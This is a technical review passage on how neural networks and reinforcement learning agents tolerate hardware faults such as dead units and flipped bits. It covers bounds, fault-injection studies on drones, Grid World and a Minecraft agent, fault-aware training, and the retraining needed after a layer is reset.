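Width helps more when failures are random. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit*, derived a bound for networks in which a small random subset of units fails. The damage from random failures varies less in a wide layer. For example, if 100 units each contribute 0.01 to the output and each fails with a probability of 5%, the output falls by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.022. With 10,000 units contributing 0.0001 each, the average fall is the same but the standard deviation is 0.002.

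The limit of 1 on activations suits the sigmoid function, which El Mhamdi and Guerraoui assumed, but not ReLU. An experimenter could measure the largest activation A on stored observations and use f × w × A instead, though this limit would hold only for those observations.

### Why depth and feedback weaken the guarantee

A failed unit in an early layer disturbs every unit in the next layer, and each of those passes its error on. In the worst case, each further layer multiplies the error by

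K × N × w

where N is the number of working units in that layer, w is the largest weight coming into it, and K is the steepest slope of the activation function (0.25 for an ordinary sigmoid). With 300 units and a largest weight of 0.1, the factor is 7.5. One lost unit could therefore shift the output 7.5 times as much as a loss one layer later, and 56 times as much as a loss two layers later. Real errors partly cancel, but the bound has to assume that they all add up, so in a deep network it may guarantee nothing useful.

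For a policy, the natural target is the intact policy's output, which makes ε′ zero. Even so, a small error in the output can cause a large loss of return, as when a slight but constant push sends a cart to the end of its rail.

With discrete actions, the bound can sometimes guarantee the return. Suppose damage shifts each action's score by at most 0.1. The highest score can fall by 0.1 and the second-highest can rise by 0.1, so the choice stays the same whenever the gap between them exceeds 0.2. If that holds in every state the intact agent visits, the damaged agent takes the same actions, reaches the same states and earns the same return. The guarantee fails if the gap is 0.2 or less in even one of those states, although choosing the other action may lower the return only slightly if the two really are almost equally good.

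### Silent units and flipped bits

Ablation usually sets a unit's output to zero, but a hardware fault can make the unit send a wrong value. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui proved that if this value has no upper limit, no network can tolerate even one such unit, because a large enough error in the last hidden layer outweighs everything the other units contribute. If each faulty unit is wrong by at most C, the one-layer bound becomes f × w × C.

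C can be enormous in a digital chip. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping one bit can change 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10^38. Fixed-point formats limit the change by covering a smaller range. In a 16-bit fixed-point number, flipping the highest bit of the whole-number part changes the value by 8 if that part has 4 bits and by 512 if it has 10.

*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) compared these two formats and one in between in a simulated drone. The format with the smallest range, which could still hold all the network's weights, tolerated flipped bits best. So how well a policy survives a fault can depend on how the chip stores numbers, even if the network and its training are identical.

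### Faults in navigating agents

Wan and colleagues studied two navigation tasks. In Grid World, an agent moves one square at a time towards a goal and must avoid traps. In the drone task, it steers from camera images and flies as far as it can without a collision. They repeated each Grid World experiment 1,000 times and each drone experiment on the finished policy 100 times, and they simulated three types of fault:

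- a transient fault, which flips a bit once;
- a stuck-at-0 fault, which holds a bit at 0 permanently;
- a stuck-at-1 fault, which holds a bit at 1 permanently.

A flipped bit that affected only one decision hardly changed the success rate in Grid World, because the agent could correct its course at the next step. A flipped bit in stored memory did far more harm because it affected every later decision.

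Stuck-at-1 faults harmed neural networks much more than stuck-at-0 faults. During training in Grid World, agents coped with up to 0.7% of bits stuck at 0, but 0.2% stuck at 1 noticeably impaired learning. The stored weights contained about seven times as many 0s as 1s, so a randomly placed stuck-at-0 fault would change the stored value only about 12% of the time, compared with 88% for a stuck-at-1 fault. Stuck-at-1 faults also tend to create large weights, so ablation to zero is more like the milder stuck-at-0 faults.

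The location of the fault also mattered. Flipped bits in the drone's camera image did little harm. Flipped bits in the weights did more harm than those in the activations, because a convolutional layer reuses each weight across the whole image. The final fully connected layer was the most vulnerable and the first two convolutional layers were among the most tolerant, the reverse of what the worst-case bound suggests. Wan and colleagues explain that the early layers end in ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch), and that both can discard faulty values. Neither follows the final layer.

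To protect a trained policy, they recorded the range of values in each layer and skipped any value that later fell more than 10% outside it. This doubled the success rate in Grid World and increased the drone's flight distance by 39%, while adding less than 3% to the running time. Skipping a value has much the same effect as setting it to zero, so the method replaces a potentially huge error with a small ablation.

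*FRL-FI* (2022) extended this work to navigating agents that share what they learn, again with simulated faults. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) describes physical attacks that briefly disturb a chip's clock. Useful glitches were harder to find for a deep Q-network than for simpler Q-learning agents. The network's calculations took many more clock cycles, which gave the attacker more moments to search, so this difficulty does not mean the network tolerated faults better.

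#### A planner and a controller in Minecraft

In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) injected errors into a much larger agent that plays Minecraft. A language model plans the steps of a task, such as collecting wood and then making a pickaxe, and a smaller controller trained by reinforcement learning chooses each movement. The errors flipped bits in the results of calculations rather than in stored weights. Each test covered at least 100 trials.

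The planner's success rate fell sharply when about 2 in 100 million bits were wrong, while the controller's fell notably only at about 1 in 10,000, a rate 5,000 times as high. Xie and colleagues attribute this mainly to how often each part runs. One bad plan can misdirect hundreds of movements, but the controller makes a new decision at every step and can often correct the last one. Part of the gap also arises because the planner does about 50 times as much arithmetic per call, so the same error rate produces far more errors each time it runs.

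Normalisation made the planner more fragile by spreading the damage from a fault, though it can soften the loss of a component in a language model. In one example, a single fault raised the average that the planner used for normalisation from 5.36 to 9.93, which distorted the whole layer. The controller's activations were more even in size, and a similar fault changed their standard deviation only from 7.05 to 7.21.

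The controller's tolerance of errors also depended on what it was doing. Errors while it searched for trees mostly sent it slightly off course, but errors while it chopped one down could ruin the attempt, because it had to strike the same block repeatedly. Its performance at collecting logs and stone dropped abruptly when the error rate exceeded 1 in 10,000 bits, but declined gradually for chicken and wool.

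### Training agents to tolerate faults

#### Injected bit errors

An agent can be trained with faults before it encounters them in use. In *BERRY*, Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated drone to reach a destination without hitting obstacles. Lowering a chip's voltage saves energy but flips some of the bits in its memory. At each update, their method calculates the weight changes once with intact memory and once with randomly flipped bits, then applies both, which trains the policy to work in either condition.

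The table gives the share of flights that reached the destination, averaged over 500 patterns of faults.

| Share of bits with errors | Ordinary training | Training with bit errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.05% | 78.2% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 33.0% | 74.8% |

Training with errors did not reduce the drone's performance when the memory was intact, and it preserved most of that performance when the memory was faulty. An error rate of 0.1% alters only about 0.8% of 8-bit weights, yet it lowered the ordinary policy's success rate by 19 percentage points. Pruning studies that remove 90% of an agent's weights are therefore a poor guide to the effects of this kind of fault.

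The 500 patterns show how much where the errors fall matters, but Wan and colleagues do not report results for different training seeds. They also give no success rate for a drone with random weights, so it is unclear how much skill the ordinary policy retained at 33%.

The specially trained drone could fly at a lower voltage among sparse obstacles than among dense ones. According to the voltage measurements, this means it tolerated about 40 times as many bit errors among the sparse obstacles.

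#### Dropout

Dropout prepares a network for units that output zero, but not for corrupted values. According to *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025), a network that loses a unit becomes one of the overlapping subnetworks that dropout has trained. But n units form 2ⁿ subnetworks, and training can sample only a tiny fraction of them, so the argument depends on whether what one subnetwork learns carries over to others through their shared weights. Nobody appears to have trained otherwise identical agents with and without dropout and compared how well they withstand the loss of units.

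#### Flat reward

Lee and Yoon's flat-reward training prepares a policy for small changes in its weights. The table shows how much of their return the agents kept when the researchers added random noise to the actions. The results are averaged over five seeds per task.

| Robot | Return kept, ordinary PPO | Return kept, flat-reward training |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 31% | 76% |
| Hopper | 46% | 61% |
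| Walker2d | 12% | 40% |

Lee and Yoon also changed the weights in random directions and found that the return varied less in the flat-reward agents. This test is closer to a hardware fault than noisy actions are, but it spreads the disturbance over many weights, while a flipped bit can change a single weight by far more.

Flatness is also an unreliable measure of how well a network tolerates lost units. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's behavior or the damage done by silencing the unit. But a small fixed change to an outgoing weight now has ten times the effect, so the reward is less flat in that direction.

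The proof that flat reward protects against altered actions depends on certain conditions. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which adapts the proof, assumes that the policy's actions have a fixed amount of randomness and that small weight changes can move the average action in any direction. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) later applies the idea for a different purpose, to stop the training of language models that learn to reason from concentrating too heavily on a narrow set of answers.

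### How much retraining does a damaged agent need?

An agent that can't tolerate damage may still be able to relearn its task. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) measured how much retraining this takes, though they were interested in control over AI models rather than in hardware. If two parties each hold part of a network, neither can run it alone unless one can rebuild the missing part with little training.

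1. Train a network and record its best score.
2. Replace the weights of one layer with new random values.
3. Retrain the network until it matches a target score, and divide the number of steps by the number that the original training needed to reach the same score.

If the original network took 50 million steps to train and the damaged one takes 20 million to recover, retraining takes 40% of the original number of steps. This share cannot exceed 100%, because training can always restart from scratch.

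They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on ImageNet, and three reinforcement learning agents. A3C and Rainbow, an extension of DQN, learned Atari games, and IMPALA learned tasks in the three-dimensional environment DeepMind Lab. For all five, they tried retraining the whole network and retraining only the reset layer. The table gives the range of the median amounts of retraining needed across the layers tested, using whichever method needed less for each layer. "Halfway" means half the improvement from an untrained network's score to the best score.

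| Network | Seeds | Cost of full recovery | Cost of halfway recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3 | 39–44% | 6–18% |
| ResNet50 | 3 | 34–36% | 2–9% |
| A3C, 44 games | 10 | 11–66% | 6–42% |
| Rainbow, 54 games, stored experience kept | 3 | 39–52% | 25–34% |
| Rainbow, 54 games, stored experience deleted | 3 | 70–71% | 49–58% |
| IMPALA, 28 tasks | 5 | 39–51% | 28–62% |

Martic and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning agents are harder to restore than image classifiers. The results clearly support this for halfway recovery in Rainbow and IMPALA, but several A3C layers need less retraining to recover fully than any layer of AlexNet.

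The amount of retraining the classifiers needed for full recovery may also depend more on the training schedule than on the damage. AlexNet's learning rate first dropped after 60,000 batches in the original training but after 30,000 in retraining. Such drops usually produce a sudden gain in accuracy. When Martic and colleagues retrained the whole network, recovering 90% of the improvement took exactly half as much training as the original for every layer, matching the ratio between the two schedules. A faster schedule might have reduced the retraining needed and widened the gap between classifiers and agents.

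#### Lost experience

Unlike a damaged classifier, which can retrain on the same labelled images, a damaged agent has to collect new experience with a policy that no longer works, and it may spend a long time in situations that teach it little about playing well. The Rainbow results support this explanation. The agent normally stores its last million steps of play, and when it kept those records from before the damage, full recovery took 39–52% instead of about 70%. For a robot, saving data from successful operation could mean that later repairs require much less retraining.

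#### Which layers cost most

The number of lost weights had little influence on how much retraining was needed. A3C's first convolutional layer holds only 0.6% of the network's weights, yet it needed the most retraining, at 66%. The layer that produces the action probabilities needed 29%. Later layers depend on the signals from earlier ones, so new random weights near the input disrupt everything that follows. The difference between early and late layers was much smaller in Rainbow and AlexNet.

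After A3C's value output was reset, recovery took 11% as much training as the original run, even though the reset leaves the agent's actions unchanged. The untrained critic may have sent misleading signals that temporarily damaged a working policy. The recovery target may also be partly responsible, because it was the best score in the original run, which even an undamaged agent might need time to match. Martic and colleagues report no test in which they retrained an intact agent, so it is hard to know how much of the retraining in each case was due to the damage.

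They also did not remove individual units. They expected that restoring a few missing weights in every layer would be easier than restoring a whole layer, because networks trained with dropout cope with similar losses. But the units in a reset layer still work and can relearn their former roles, whereas in broken hardware the remaining units must take over for dead ones.

#### Learning around a permanent fault

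In Grid World, Wan and colleagues found that retraining with the fault still present had limits. Once the share of stuck bits passed a certain level, 1,000 more episodes brought no obvious improvement. By then the agent rarely tried new actions, so it seldom discovered ways around the fault. Making the agent explore more whenever its reward dropped made almost all transient faults in the first 800 episodes harmless, but reduced the harm from permanent faults by only 10%.

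The drones trained with bit errors adapted to permanent faults much better. At a given voltage, a chip's faulty bits stay in the same places, so a policy can learn to work with that pattern. At one very low voltage, a drone trained only on random errors reached its destination in 63.8% of flights. Wan and colleagues then trained it for 6,000 more steps with the chip's own errors, which raised its success rate to 84.8%, almost the same as the 85.2% at normal voltage. The extra training used 2,711 joules, about as much energy as eleven flights.
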